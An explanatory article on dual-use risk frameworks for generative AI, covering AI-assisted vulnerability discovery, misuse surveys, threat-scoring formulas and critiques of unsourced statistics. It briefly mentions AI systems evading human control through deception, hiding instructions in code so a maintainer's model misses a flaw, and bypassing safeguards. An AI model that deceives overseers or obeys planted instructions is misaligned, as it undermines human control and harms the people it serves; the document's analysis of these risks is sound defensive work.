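# Dual-use risk frameworks for generative AI: how surveys of threats and defences shape mitigation

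## What a dual-use risk framework is

Generative AI models learn from large collections of text, images, sound or computer code and then produce new material of the same kind. Many of their abilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A dual-use risk framework is a written scheme that links possible harmful uses of AI to ways of assessing them and to safeguards, with the aim of keeping the benefits. Companies, governments and research bodies write these frameworks mainly to address misuse, which is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm.

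For example, a model that finds flaws in software reads a program's code, looks for a place where unexpected input would make the program misbehave, and may then write an exploit, a piece of code that triggers the flaw. The program's maintainers want this output because it shows them what to repair and a working exploit proves that the flaw is real, but criminals also want it so they can break into computers running the program.

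In the spring of 2026, there were reports of both defenders and attackers using generative AI. Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers, across every major operating system and web browser. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, used the same model to help it ship 271 extra fixes in its April release, more than 20 times its monthly average. That figure comes from Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, a page that promotes the company's security work. In May, Google announced in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that it had for the first time caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that a criminal group had aimed the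 exploit at the two-factor login of a popular open-source administration tool and planned to use it on a mass scale. The group's mistakes probably hindered the plan, and a patch is now available. SiliconANGLE called this the first confirmed case of its kind, though Google said only that it believes AI was involved.

### Where the idea comes from

People worried about dual use long before they worried about AI. *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* (Barrett, Boyd and colleagues, 2024) traces the dilemma to the industrial synthesis of ammonia, which transformed farming through fertilisers. The paper also links it to the chemical weapons of the First World War. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) follows the dilemma through the Manhattan Project and then biology. In 1975 a conference at Asilomar proposed a moratorium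 on genetic engineering. In 2012 two groups of scientists published work that had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between mammals. They defended the work as essential to public health, but many colleagues doubted this, and the US government froze funding until 2017.

The term "dual-use" has several meanings. In US export law, a dual-use item is one with both civil and military (or terrorist) applications. Other writers apply the term to any technology that people could use for good or bad purposes. Grinbaum and Adomaitis object that this definition includes kitchen knives, even though nobody would blame a knife's manufacturer for a stabbing. They suggest limiting the term to technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. Biologists mostly use a definition from the Fink Report, a 2004 study by the US National Research Council. It covers research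 that could reasonably lead to knowledge or products that others could directly divert to threaten public health, the environment or national security, and the life sciences' rules on dual-use research build on it. The flaw-finding model, unlike the knife, has the potential for large-scale harm, because one flaw in a widely used program exposes every computer that runs it.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) gave an early statement of the problem for AI in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which had 26 authors and followed a workshop at Oxford in February 2017. They argued that AI is dual-use in the way human intelligence is, because some tasks that take intelligence are benign and others are not. One example was software that examines programs for vulnerabilities. Unless defences improved, they expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, so that more people could mount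 them against more targets. They also expected attacks that no human could carry out unaided, and they expected attacks to become generally more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

One of their invented scenarios resembles the example above. Neural networks improve "fuzzing", which means feeding a program odd inputs until it breaks, and this makes large companies' systems safer for a year or two. Then organised criminals adopt the technique and infect hundreds of millions of devices, mostly older phones, laptops and household gadgets. In 2026, the big batch of Firefox fixes and Google's report of a criminal exploit were a month apart, but two cases are too few to establish how far attackers usually lag behind defenders.

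Brundage and colleagues recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, that researchers let possible misuse influence their priorities, that the field borrow practices from areas such as computer security, and that more kinds of experts join the discussion. They surveyed threats and proposed an agenda, but did not yet tie a measured ability to a required safeguard.

### The US definition and what became of it

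President Joe Biden moved the idea into US policy in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) in the Federal Register. Under section 3(k), a "dual-use foundation model" is an AI model that meets all of these conditions:

- its developer trained it on broad data;
- it generally uses self-supervision, meaning that it learns from raw data without human labels;
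- it contains at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model;
- it is applicable across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The order lists three examples of such tasks. The first is substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is powerful offensive hacking through automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, which matches the flaw-finding model almost exactly. The third is evading human control through deception, which doesn't require a malicious user, so the definition covered somewhat more than misuse.

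A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous use. Classification therefore depended on what the model could do, regardless of how people used it. This seems right to us as a starting point, but only because safeguards can fail.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, can also try to remove them. The size condition is harder to defend, because a small model trained narrowly on code could find flaws just as well and still fall outside the definition. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, pointed out that AI researchers often use "foundation model" without a minimum size, and that not every foundation model shows dual-use capabilities.

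President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), but the term remained in use. The US standards agency NIST had already used it in draft guidelines on misuse, and a year later *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) still took part of its scope from the revoked definition.

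A related category returned on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose hacking ability crosses a threshold that officials set through a classified benchmarking process. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the order creates no licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service argues in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that this approach treats advanced AI systems as potential dual-use tools, much like the sensors and lasers under the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls. The threshold is secret, and the White House finished the accompanying framework by early August, according to Axios' *White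 House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The administration had still not published it by 13 October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*.

### The parts of a framework

Frameworks differ in wording, and many leave steps out. A complete one begins with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want, what they can do and the steps they would take. For the flaw-finding model, the attacker might be a criminal group with some programming skill that must find a flaw, write an exploit and run it successfully against many machines. The group in Google's case apparently made mistakes in the last step, which a threat model that covered only finding the flaw would miss. Surveys of real incidents can supply such detail. Jackson and colleagues cite a case from early 2025 in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent against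 17 organisations in one month. They also found that the thresholds in company frameworks are typically not based on specific threat models.

The next step is to assess what the model can do and how much uplift it provides, meaning the extra ability it gives a user over what they could do without it. Testers could give the same faulty program to two groups of programmers, one with the model and one with ordinary scanning tools, and compare the results. The results will depend on the programmers' skill, since an expert may only save time, while a novice may become able to carry out an attack that was previously out of reach. Testers can learn from a survey which steps attackers find hard and what tools they already have. Without that baseline, a high score on a flaw-finding test is difficult to interpret.

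A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. In the frameworks that Jackson and colleagues compared, Amazon's threshold is "material uplift", beyond other public research and tools, that would let a moderately skilled person discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. One of the conditions set by Magic, an AI company, is that a malicious expert's cost of discovering new zero-days falls at least tenfold. These thresholds concern different attackers, so a model could cross one and not the other. Surveys can provide evidence about where serious harm begins, but how much harm is tolerable is a value judgement that the framework's writers have to make.

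Safeguards are actions that lower the likelihood or severity of harm. A developer could train the flaw-finding model to refuse all requests for exploits, but that would also deny them to the maintainer who needs proof of a flaw. It could instead reserve the full ability for verified maintainers, or give them earlier access so that they can release patches before attacks begin. Such choices matter because, as Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, whether an AI system favours attack or protection depends on how people develop, deploy and control it. They also think attackers often have the easier job, since exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. Surveys of defences list the options and, at their best, the known failures of each. Barrett and colleagues, for example, include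 detectors of AI-written text but warn that paraphrasing the text can defeat them.

Frameworks call the risk that remains after mitigation residual risk. A thief may take over a verified maintainer's account, another developer may publish a similar model without restrictions, and owners of old devices may never install patches. Someone has to decide whether to accept this risk. The most useful survey evidence for that decision is probably a record of failed safeguards, which companies have little commercial reason to publish.

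The last part is review, which means repeating the earlier steps as models and attackers change. Jackson and colleagues note that by November 2025 Anthropic was reporting a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work on its own. In the extortion case from earlier that year, humans had still been heavily involved in directing operations, so a survey completed that summer would have needed an update by winter.

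### Five kinds of survey

For risk frameworks, a survey is any systematic collection of evidence on AI threats or defences. Polling people with a questionnaire is only one way to collect this evidence. Another is a literature review, which gathers published research. In a systematic review, the strict form of literature review, researchers state their search terms, inclusion rules and coding so that others can repeat the work. A literature review of automated flaw-finding would show what researchers have demonstrated, but the number of papers would be a poor guide to the number of attacks.

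Expert studies collect the judgement of people who know the field. Brundage and colleagues combined a workshop with their own later research. Barrett and colleagues summarised a one-day meeting at Google on 27 June 2023, where participants asked how attackers could use generative AI, how security measures should change in response, and which technologies might help with countermeasures. They say their list contains the attacks that speakers and panellists happened to mention, in no order of importance, so an attack's absence from the list is weak evidence that it does not matter.

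Incident and threat-intelligence reviews, such as Google's, document what attackers have done. They give the most direct evidence of real harm, but they cover only what investigators detect and choose to disclose, and the publisher is often a company that sells security products.

Reviews of existing frameworks compare what organisations have already adopted. Jackson and colleagues reviewed companies that had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises on AI risk. They found, for instance, that xAI relied on a "basic refusal policy" for hacking and had not yet published a cyber threshold. Reviews like this are good at exposing gaps, but agreement between companies is less informative because they may have copied one another.

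Reviews of safeguards in use cover the protections that developers run and how well these work. For the flaw-finding model, such a review would cover how a company checks that a person requesting an exploit maintains the program, and how often impostors get through. Many documents mix several kinds of evidence. Jackson and colleagues, for example, also draw on threat reports from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

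### Harm done with AI and attacks on AI

Surveys often catalogue two different problems together, harm done with AI and attacks on AI systems. A criminal does the first by using a model to find a flaw in a browser, and the second by hiding instructions in a program's code so that the maintainer's model overlooks a flaw. Brundage and colleagues covered both because they defined malicious use loosely, as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. Barrett and colleagues separate AI-powered attacks from the weaknesses of AI systems, and many of the weaknesses they list don't involve misuse. In one case, a New York lawyer submitted a filing citing six court cases that ChatGPT had made up, though nobody meant any harm.

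Misuse of AI and attacks on AI systems need different remedies. Limiting who may use a model that finds software flaws does not protect a maintainer whose own model processes poisoned code. The two problems overlap when someone attacks an AI system to misuse it, for example by bypassing its safeguards or stealing its parameters. Misuse frameworks have to cover those attacks even if they leave the rest of AI security to others.

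### When a survey has informed a framework

A framework may resemble an earlier survey because both drew on the same news. Documenting influence requires a citation, an acknowledgement or the adopter's own statement. By this test, Executive Order 14110 influenced the work of Jackson and colleagues, who quote its definition. Grinbaum and Adomaitis compare the 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues with the governance commitments that OpenAI published five years later, and observe that the commitments echo the concerns of dual-use research. This observation establishes only a resemblance. Influence on OpenAI is quite plausible, since three of the report's authors gave OpenAI as their affiliation, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, but that connection does not document it. Outsiders cannot apply the test to the classified threshold under Executive Order 14409 because they cannot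 see what evidence officials used to set it.

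## How surveys catalogue harmful uses, and how far their numbers can be trusted

Researchers who survey threats compile lists of harmful uses of AI from papers, conference talks and incident reports. People who write risk frameworks can use these lists to decide which abilities to test for. To make a list, the researchers search for material, screen it, code what remains by common criteria, group the results and check them. Choices at any of these steps can change the list a good deal, and readers easily overlook those choices once people start quoting a single number from the survey.

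### Searching and screening

A good survey lets anyone repeat its search. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) covers 123 papers on using AI to produce and share information about cyber threats. "SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", the security field's name for a survey that organises what researchers know. The paper lists the venues it covered and the exact queries used in Google Scholar and in DBLP, a bibliography of computer science, so sceptical readers can rerun the queries and look for papers the survey missed.

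Screening removes items that matched the search words but don't belong, and it can discard most of them. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, searched the academic database Scopus on 8 June 2026 for language models together with terms such as "penetration test", a break-in authorised by a system's owner. The search returned 215 candidates. The survey kept only papers in English from 2023 or later whose main contribution was a prototype that the researchers had run. A language model also had to drive the system, and the system had to execute offensive actions. Only 35 papers met all these criteria.

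Ten days later they searched the papers that cited two early papers, to catch preprints that Scopus had missed. They found 186 more candidates and kept 19, bringing the total to 54.

The survey's inclusion rules matter as much as its total of 54 papers on "autonomous" attack agents. It includes systems in which a human approves each command, because such systems still generate and propose the attack. That is reasonable, but a reader who knew only the total and the word "autonomous" would think some of these agents more independent than they are. The survey also includes systems whether or not a criminal has ever used them.

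### Coding different sources by the same criteria

Coding means answering the same questions about every item so that the items can be compared. *SoK: On the Offensive Potential of AI* (Schröer, Apruzzese and colleagues, 2024) codes four very different kinds of evidence: 95 research papers; 38 briefings from industry events such as Black Hat, a large security conference; a questionnaire given to 549 people of varied backgrounds; and the opinions of 12 experts. It introduces one set of criteria for all four, based on the essential technological factors in an attack that uses AI. The criteria cover risks to people as well as to computer systems.

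Each kind of evidence has weaknesses that the others can partly make up for. Academics tend to publish new attacks, so their papers may omit crude methods that work well. Conference talks show what practitioners have built or encountered, though organisers probably favour the more exciting ones. Members of the public can report what worries them even if they don't know how it works. Experts know more, but 12 people can easily overlook the same thing.

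Schröer and colleagues conclude that people can already use AI offensively in several worrying ways, including some that earlier surveys overlooked. They call their work a foothold for addressing the threat, which seems fair. It is good evidence of the range of possible attacks but not of how often each one happens, because its 549 answers about AI threats are opinions.

Outsiders can easily check the survey's methods because its public repository contains the code for the automated text analysis, the questionnaires for laypeople and experts, and the instructions the experts had to follow when writing their statements. Readers who suspect that a leading question produced a result can check its wording.

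### One case coded: AI-written phishing

Phishing is the use of messages to trick someone into giving up a password, money or access. When risks are divided into those to people and those to systems, phishing counts first as a risk to people, although the attacker may only want the victim's password to enter a company's network.

A coder then needs to record what the AI does. *SoK: The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations* (Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five common tasks: prediction, generation, analysis, retrieval and decision making. In a phishing campaign, writing the message is generation, searching social media for a disgruntled employee to target is retrieval, and grouping information about an organisation's staff to find good targets is analysis. One campaign can therefore appear under several headings, and a survey that counts entries may count it more than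 once.

The coder would also record the stage of the attack. Many surveys take their stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public table of the tactics attackers use against organisations, from early reconnaissance to the final damage. Phishing belongs near the beginning. The attacker can run the model on their own equipment or through an online service, outside the victim's network, so the victim's security team is unlikely to notice the model being used.

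A survey can also record how much of the work the AI did. *A double-edged bleeding edge*, by the security company Sophos, separates attacks into three types. In an AI-generated attack, the model produces something such as a phishing message and a human takes over. In an AI-augmented attack, the human and the AI share responsibility. In an AI-orchestrated attack, the human sets the goal and the AI carries out the attack. In a survey without this field, a fraudster who asks a chatbot for one email and a system that finds victims, writes to them and answers their replies would both appear as "AI phishing".

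After describing a use, researchers may want to rate it. Mirsky and colleagues asked experts to score each capability from 1 to 7 on four aspects:

- profit (P), the attacker's gain from using AI instead of other methods, assuming the tool already exists;
- achievability (A), how easily the attacker can build, train, test and deploy the AI;
- defeatability (D), how easily a defender can detect or prevent the attack;
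- harm (H), the physical, physiological or monetary damage, including the cost of dealing with the attack.

They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and combined them. The attacker's motivation is the average of profit and achievability, M = (P + A) / 2. Risk is motivation divided by defeatability, R = M / D, and the threat score is harm times risk, T = H × M / D. They call a threat significant when T exceeds 1, which can happen only when motivation is greater than defeatability, because harm cannot exceed 1.

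Suppose, hypothetically, that an expert rates AI-written phishing 6 for profit, 6 for achievability, 4 for defeatability and 5 for harm. After rescaling, these become 0.83, 0.83, 0.5 and 0.67. Motivation is 0.83 and risk is 1.67, so the threat score is 1.11, which is above the cutoff of 1 and makes phishing a significant threat. If the expert lowers harm by one point, the score drops to 0.83 and phishing is no longer significant. Averaging over many experts makes such swings smaller, but the cutoff still depends on the formula, which treats a point of defeatability as the same size as a point of motivation or harm. Nothing in the questionnaire establishes that these points are equal.

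Phishing campaigns ranked sixth, even though the experts thought them relatively easy to defeat. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that AI increases both the number and the quality of the messages, so some will get through even if 99 per cent fail.

### What a ranking by 22 experts can show

To compile their list, Mirsky and colleagues divided the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK among five academic workgroups according to expertise. Each group reviewed the literature on how attackers have used or could use AI for its assigned tactics, and the groups then checked one another's work. The resulting list has 33 offensive capabilities in seven categories: automation, campaign resilience, credential theft, exploit development, information gathering, social engineering and stealth.

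They then gave 204 questions to 22 experts in AI and cybersecurity. Half came from academia and half from industry. The industry half included people from government agencies, so the results cannot show whether governments see the threat differently from companies. The experts' top three threats were impersonation (for example with a faked voice), spear phishing (phishing tailored to a particular victim) and theft of AI models, which is an attack on AI.

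Only three capabilities appeared in both industry's and academia's top tens: impersonation, spear phishing and model theft. Industry ranked reverse engineering first, meaning the use of AI to work out how a program functions, and worried about losing intellectual property. Academics ranked biometric spoofing first, such as fooling a facial recognition system, which wasn't in industry's top ten. The paper suggests that academics know biometric attacks well from their own research, whereas few organisations rely on biometric security. If so, the rankings partly reflect what the respondents work on.

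Automated discovery of software flaws, which Anthropic and Mozilla used heavily in the spring of 2026, came twelfth overall. Industry ranked it ninth, and academics left it out of their top ten.

The paper justifies its small sample on the grounds that experts in both fields are busy and hard to reach, which is surely true. It gives a margin of error of about 20 per cent, assuming 100,000 eligible people. But that calculation is for a random sample, and 22 people willing to answer 204 questions are very unlikely to be one. The comparison between industry and academia has only 11 people on each side, so the same formula would give each side a margin of about 30 per cent.

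The paper's totals are also slightly inconsistent. The summary of findings gives 24 significant threats out of 33 capabilities, while the results section gives 23, or 72 per cent. The ranking contains 32 capabilities, and 23 out of 32 is 72 per cent. The error hardly affects the argument, but anyone who copies "24 of 33" into a policy document will repeat a number that the paper's own ranking doesn't support.

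We would use this survey as a checklist and as a record of why experts worried about some attacks more than others. Treating its threat scores as probabilities would be a mistake.

### Catalogues of incidents and of tools

Other researchers study misuse that has already happened. In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a taxonomy from the academic literature and about 200 reported incidents between January 2023 and March 2024. They sorted the incidents by tactic and goal, and separated misuse of a model's abilities from attacks on the model itself. Most cases involved easily available abilities and needed little technical skill. Faking a real person's likeness was among the most common tactics, which fits the high rank experts had given impersonation.

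This design can show that a kind of misuse happens and roughly how people do it. It cannot give the true share of each kind, because journalists report a faked video of a politician much more readily than they report a chatbot's help with a fraudulent invoice. Victims may also never learn that AI was involved. Companies' own reports on misuse of their models fill part of this gap, since a company can see what its users ask for.

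Waiting for incidents would be a dangerous way to collect evidence about biological weapons. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe instead surveyed the tools in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025). These tools are specialised models that help scientists with tasks such as designing proteins or predicting a virus's properties. The researchers identified 1,107 tools and assessed 57 of the most advanced for what they could contribute to misuse and how accessible they were. They put 13 in the group of greatest concern, and about six in ten of those were fully open.

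People writing a framework can use such an index to see which tools deserve attention first and which are already beyond their developers' control. A high rating is best read as a reason to test a tool more closely, not as proof that someone with the tool could produce a weapon, which would also take materials, laboratory skill and intent.

### Counting papers as if they were attacks

A survey can also rely on software to sort publications. In *The dual-use dilemma of generative artificial intelligence in cybersecurity*, Chlasta (2026) searched two academic databases, IEEE Xplore and SpringerLink, for the keywords "cybersecurity" and "AI". The search returned 3,389 publications from 1993 to 2025, far more than a small team could read closely.

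The software, litstudy, processes titles, abstracts and keywords. It finds common phrases and then looks for topics using non-negative matrix factorisation. This method starts with a large table that has a row for every publication and a column for every word. It approximates that table with two smaller ones, one linking publications to topics and the other linking topics to words. A person then interprets each topic from its most prominent words.

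Language models were the largest topic, with 734 publications, or 21.88 per cent. Blockchain and cyberattacks had 394 each, generative coding had 296, and malware had 70. Chlasta also found that the number of publications rose from seven in 2022 to 435 in 2023 and 1,848 in 2024.

Automated counting is quick, repeatable and useful for seeing where researchers' attention has gone, but some details here call for caution. The most prominent words in the "malware" topic are "education", "malware" and "higher", so it may well include papers about universities. The two databases supplied 1,647 and 1,742 publications, which add up to 3,389, the size of the collection after duplicates were removed. Either there were no duplicates or the individual figures already excluded them. The count of 734 is also given as 21.88 per cent, which implies a total of about 3,355 rather than 3,389.

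The figure for 2022 is the oddest, because seven publications is very few for a year when AI was already a busy subject in security research. The paper by Mirsky and colleagues, from that period, alone cites more than 250 works. Some of the apparent surge may come from how the databases index or return results, though interest in language models clearly did grow.

Even a perfect count of publications would measure research rather than misuse. Chlasta writes that malicious actors increasingly use generative AI, but growth in publications cannot establish that, and many of the publications are about defence. Schröer, Pajola and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploiting AI for Attacks* that researchers have spent over two decades studying AI's role in strengthening organisations' security, and that much of the attention has gone to constructive uses. A search for "cybersecurity" and "AI" will pick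 up all of this work.

Even the number of papers about an attack is a poor guide to how often criminals use it. A researcher can publish ten variations on an attack that no criminal uses because a stolen password is cheaper, and thousands of fraudsters can use a chatbot in a way too simple to be worth a paper.

Surveys of the literature are valuable because a published demonstration is often the earliest public sign that an attack is possible, and a defender who waits for confirmed cases may start too late. This justification holds as long as researchers code laboratory demonstrations separately from attacks on actual victims. When they merge the two, readers can't tell how many of the attacks counted have been used to cause harm.

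### Repeating a figure without a source

*Large Language Models (LLMs) and Generative AI in Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Ahi and Valizadeh, 2026) reports that malware made with the help of language models rose from 2 per cent of detections in 2021 to a projected 50 per cent in 2025.

| Year | Malware detections (millions) | Share assisted by language models | Assisted detections (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
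| 2021 | 83.3 | 2% | 1.7 |
| 2022 | 104.5 | 5% | 5.2 |
| 2023 | 150.0 | 15% | 22.5 |
| 2024 | 184.3 | 30% | 55.3 |
| 2025 | 221.2 | 50% | 110.6 |

Ahi and Valizadeh credit the table to the *2024 Cybersecurity Almanac* (Morgan, 2024), a collection of facts and predictions about cybercrime published by Cybersecurity Ventures, and say they analysed the publisher's data. The almanac gives no yearly totals for malware detections and no share for language models. Their reference is dated 2 January 2024, but the almanac came out on 24 June, so they may have used a different page from the same publisher. If so, a reader cannot find that page from the reference.

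One passage in the almanac seems to conflict with the table. Morgan cites IBM's threat-intelligence team, which had not yet seen any campaigns engineered with AI. The team had found more than 800,000 posts mentioning "AI" or "GPT" on illicit markets and dark web forums in 2023, and took them as a sign of interest. The table lists 22.5 million detections of malware made with a language model's help for the same year. Both statements could be true, because a criminal might use a chatbot to write part of a program without AI running the campaign. Still, it is strange that the table's apparent source includes IBM's observation but none of the table's numbers.

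The table's starting point is also implausible, because it implies almost 1.7 million assisted detections in 2021. Few people then had access to a language model that could write useful code, and ChatGPT did not come out until November 2022.

Ahi and Valizadeh do not describe how the AI-generated malware was identified. Antivirus software recognises a malicious file by its code or behaviour, and neither normally shows who or what wrote it. Investigators can sometimes tell, because malware that contacts a language model while it runs may contain the instructions it sends to the model, or because an AI company may be able to match a program to a user's conversation. Unusually tidy code is weaker evidence, since people write it too. These methods can settle individual cases, but it is hard to see how they could sort 221 million detections a year.

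The category is also unclear. In the abstract, the 50 per cent figure refers to malware that language models "generated", but in the table it refers to malware that they "assisted". A program that a model wrote entirely is quite different from one in which it corrected a single line.

Other references in the paper also do not match the claims they are cited for. Ahi and Valizadeh cite the Chinese government's interim measures on generative AI as the source for reports of sophisticated phishing emails, and Japan's national AI strategy as the source for new malware that AI may have refined. They say they reviewed more than 70 papers, reports and technical documents, but give no search terms or rules for inclusion.

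We don't think a risk estimate should use the 50 per cent figure. The true share might be large by now, because many programmers use AI for ordinary work and criminals have little reason to avoid it, but this table gives no evidence either way.

In 2025, researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and Safe Security, a company that sells cyber-risk products, released a working paper called *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*. The paper reported that AI was behind roughly 80 per cent of about 2,800 incidents of ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the paper attributed AI use to almost every major ransomware group without evidence. It even included Emotet, malware that dates from well before the current generation of AI. MIT took the paper down that autumn, and the researchers who wrote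 it said they were revising it.

People repeat such a percentage because it fits into a headline or the opening of a policy paper, and a university's name makes it look trustworthy. A later survey may then find five documents that agree because they all copied the same source. The error can also enter risk frameworks, for example if an official uses the share of AI-assisted attacks to estimate how much damage a new model would add.

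Surveys have to rely on other people's data, since no research team can examine every attack itself. A survey that cites its sources properly makes errors easier to catch. Beaumont, for example, could object to the ransomware paper because it named the groups it had classified. At a minimum, a reader should be able to trace a number to the original data and find out there how someone decided that AI was involved. If the reader can't, the survey should leave the number out or label it a guess.

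### Describing models that others have overtaken

Surveys take time to write and publish, and AI has changed quickly in the meantime. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) looks back at a survey that Mirsky and colleagues first posted in July 2021 and revised in January 2023. They concluded that AI mainly helps with the early steps of an attack, because the technology was "not mature enough" for agents that attack without human supervision. They also thought it unlikely that autonomous botnets would soon be able to navigate a network as complex as an organisation's.

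That was sensible given the models they knew. They were writing mostly about systems trained for a single purpose, such as producing deepfakes or guessing passwords, and they pointed out that an attacker could not easily train such a system for an unfamiliar network. General-purpose language models removed much of this obstacle because they already contain broad knowledge of computers and can interpret a network's responses as they go. In November 2025, Anthropic reported the espionage campaign in which AI did most of the tactical work.

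The expert ratings became outdated in the same way. The experts placed next-hop targeting (choosing the next machine to attack after breaking into a network) among the least threatening capabilities on the list, below the threshold for a significant threat. In 2025, *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* listed it among the automation capabilities that research covers well.

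People have also expected attacks too early. Brundage and colleagues cited a questionnaire at the Black Hat conference in which 62 per cent of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. When they published their report in 2018, they knew of no publicly documented attack of this kind. Mirsky and colleagues cite a similar questionnaire from 2020, in which 49 per cent of 102 cybersecurity organisations expected to see offensive AI within 12 months. A framework that followed the expectations of 2018 would have introduced safeguards early, and relying on the expert ranking a few years later would have delayed its safeguards against autonomous attacks.

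Survey authors cannot prevent this, but they can limit the damage. The simplest way is to give the date of the last search, as *Recognition Without Mitigation* does, and to name the models behind each result. Readers can then treat a statement such as "AI cannot yet do this" as a record of what particular systems could do at a particular time, and a later team can repeat the test. Publication dates are a poor substitute for search dates. Chlasta submitted the topic count in June 2025, and it appeared in March 2026. By then, few of the publications it counted could have examined the newest models.

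A list of capabilities also tends to last longer than the scores attached to it. When researchers revisited the 2021 catalogue in 2025, the judgement about autonomous agents was out of date, but they could still check which entries the new literature had reached. Someone maintaining a risk framework could likewise keep the old list of harmful uses and retest each entry whenever a stronger model appears.

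## How surveys compare attackers' gains with defenders' gains

A list of harmful uses is not enough to decide what a framework should restrict, because blocking an ability may hurt defenders more than attackers. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from child protection. Training a model to avoid every topic involving children hinders people who want to make abuse material, but it also stops experts from using the model to detect that material. Those experts may have to use less secure open-weight models, which attackers already customise for their own ends.

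Choosing a restriction requires some estimate of the offence–defence balance, or whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more in a given field and period. Surveys that cover both sides mostly describe this balance without measuring it, and they disagree about which side benefits more.

### The Google workshop and its goals

The 2023 workshop that Barrett and colleagues summarised gave roughly equal time to both sides. Its speakers expected attackers to use generative AI for tailored phishing, deepfakes and automated cyberattacks, and expected lower costs to bring in people who had previously lacked the skill. For defenders they proposed:

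- detectors of AI-written content;
- watermarks, which are hidden statistical signals in a model's output;
- analysis of disguised code;
- automated penetration testing;
- checks that combine text, images and video;
- personalised training for security staff;
- sharing work between people and AI.

Surveys often list the same ability as a gain for both attackers and defenders. A model that understands code can write malware but can also unscramble code that malware authors have scrambled to avoid detection.

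Barrett and colleagues did not say which side would gain more in the long run, and expected several unpredictable years either way. But they thought attackers had the advantage in disguising malware, because only one version has to get through.

They also set four goals for the next year or two, with mixed results. One was a thorough study of how well models handle code, because the evidence in 2023 was anecdotal. Researchers have since produced plenty of evidence. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the internet-security engineer Rescorla (2026) calls models very effective at finding and exploiting flaws, and cites Mozilla's experience with Firefox. Another goal was to make models write secure code. Progress on this is harder to judge because engineers now receive more AI-written code than they can easily review and often have to trust it.

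Another of the workshop's short-term goals was a list of situations in which detectors and watermarks work despite their weaknesses. In one test that Barrett and colleagues cite, five rounds of paraphrasing cut a watermark detector's success rate from 97 to 15 per cent. Three years later, Rescorla still thinks that nobody can reliably detect much of the harmful content AI produces, and would rather have publishers prove where genuine content came from. The last short-term goal was a shared collection of the best attacks and defences, with a service that would let anyone use the defences. Public databases such as MITRE ATLAS, which documents attacks on AI systems, partly meet this goal, but they don't provide a ready-made detection service.

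The six long-term goals were broader:

- combining technical solutions with social ones, such as legal liability and online reputation systems;
- using several lines of defence;
- reflecting the values of different cultures;
- making research affordable outside large companies;
- building partnerships between government, academia and industry;
- "grounding" a model's answers, which means tying them to authoritative sources.

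Companies have at least adopted the language of layered defence. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI says it cannot rely on any single kind of safeguard. Research has become cheaper because anyone can now adapt a capable open-weight model, although training a new one still costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Meeting the goal of cheaper research has strengthened attackers as well as defenders, as Barrett and colleagues warned openness would. The biggest change, the improvement in code analysis, probably had little to do with the workshop, since commercial demand for coding tools would have produced it anyway.

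### Five fields with different balances

Between March 2024 and January 2025, Kelley and colleagues, four of whom work at Google, held five six-hour workshops with professionals who fight online harm, one each on child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. The 43 participants came from civil society, industry and academia in 15 countries. They described memorable experiences with generative AI, had a 45-minute lesson on the technology, predicted changes over the next year or two, and discussed how attackers might use it. Finally, they wrote optimistic stories, set two years ahead, in which AI reduced harm in their field. Four researchers coded the transcripts and 252 cards and stories, resolving disagreements through discussion.

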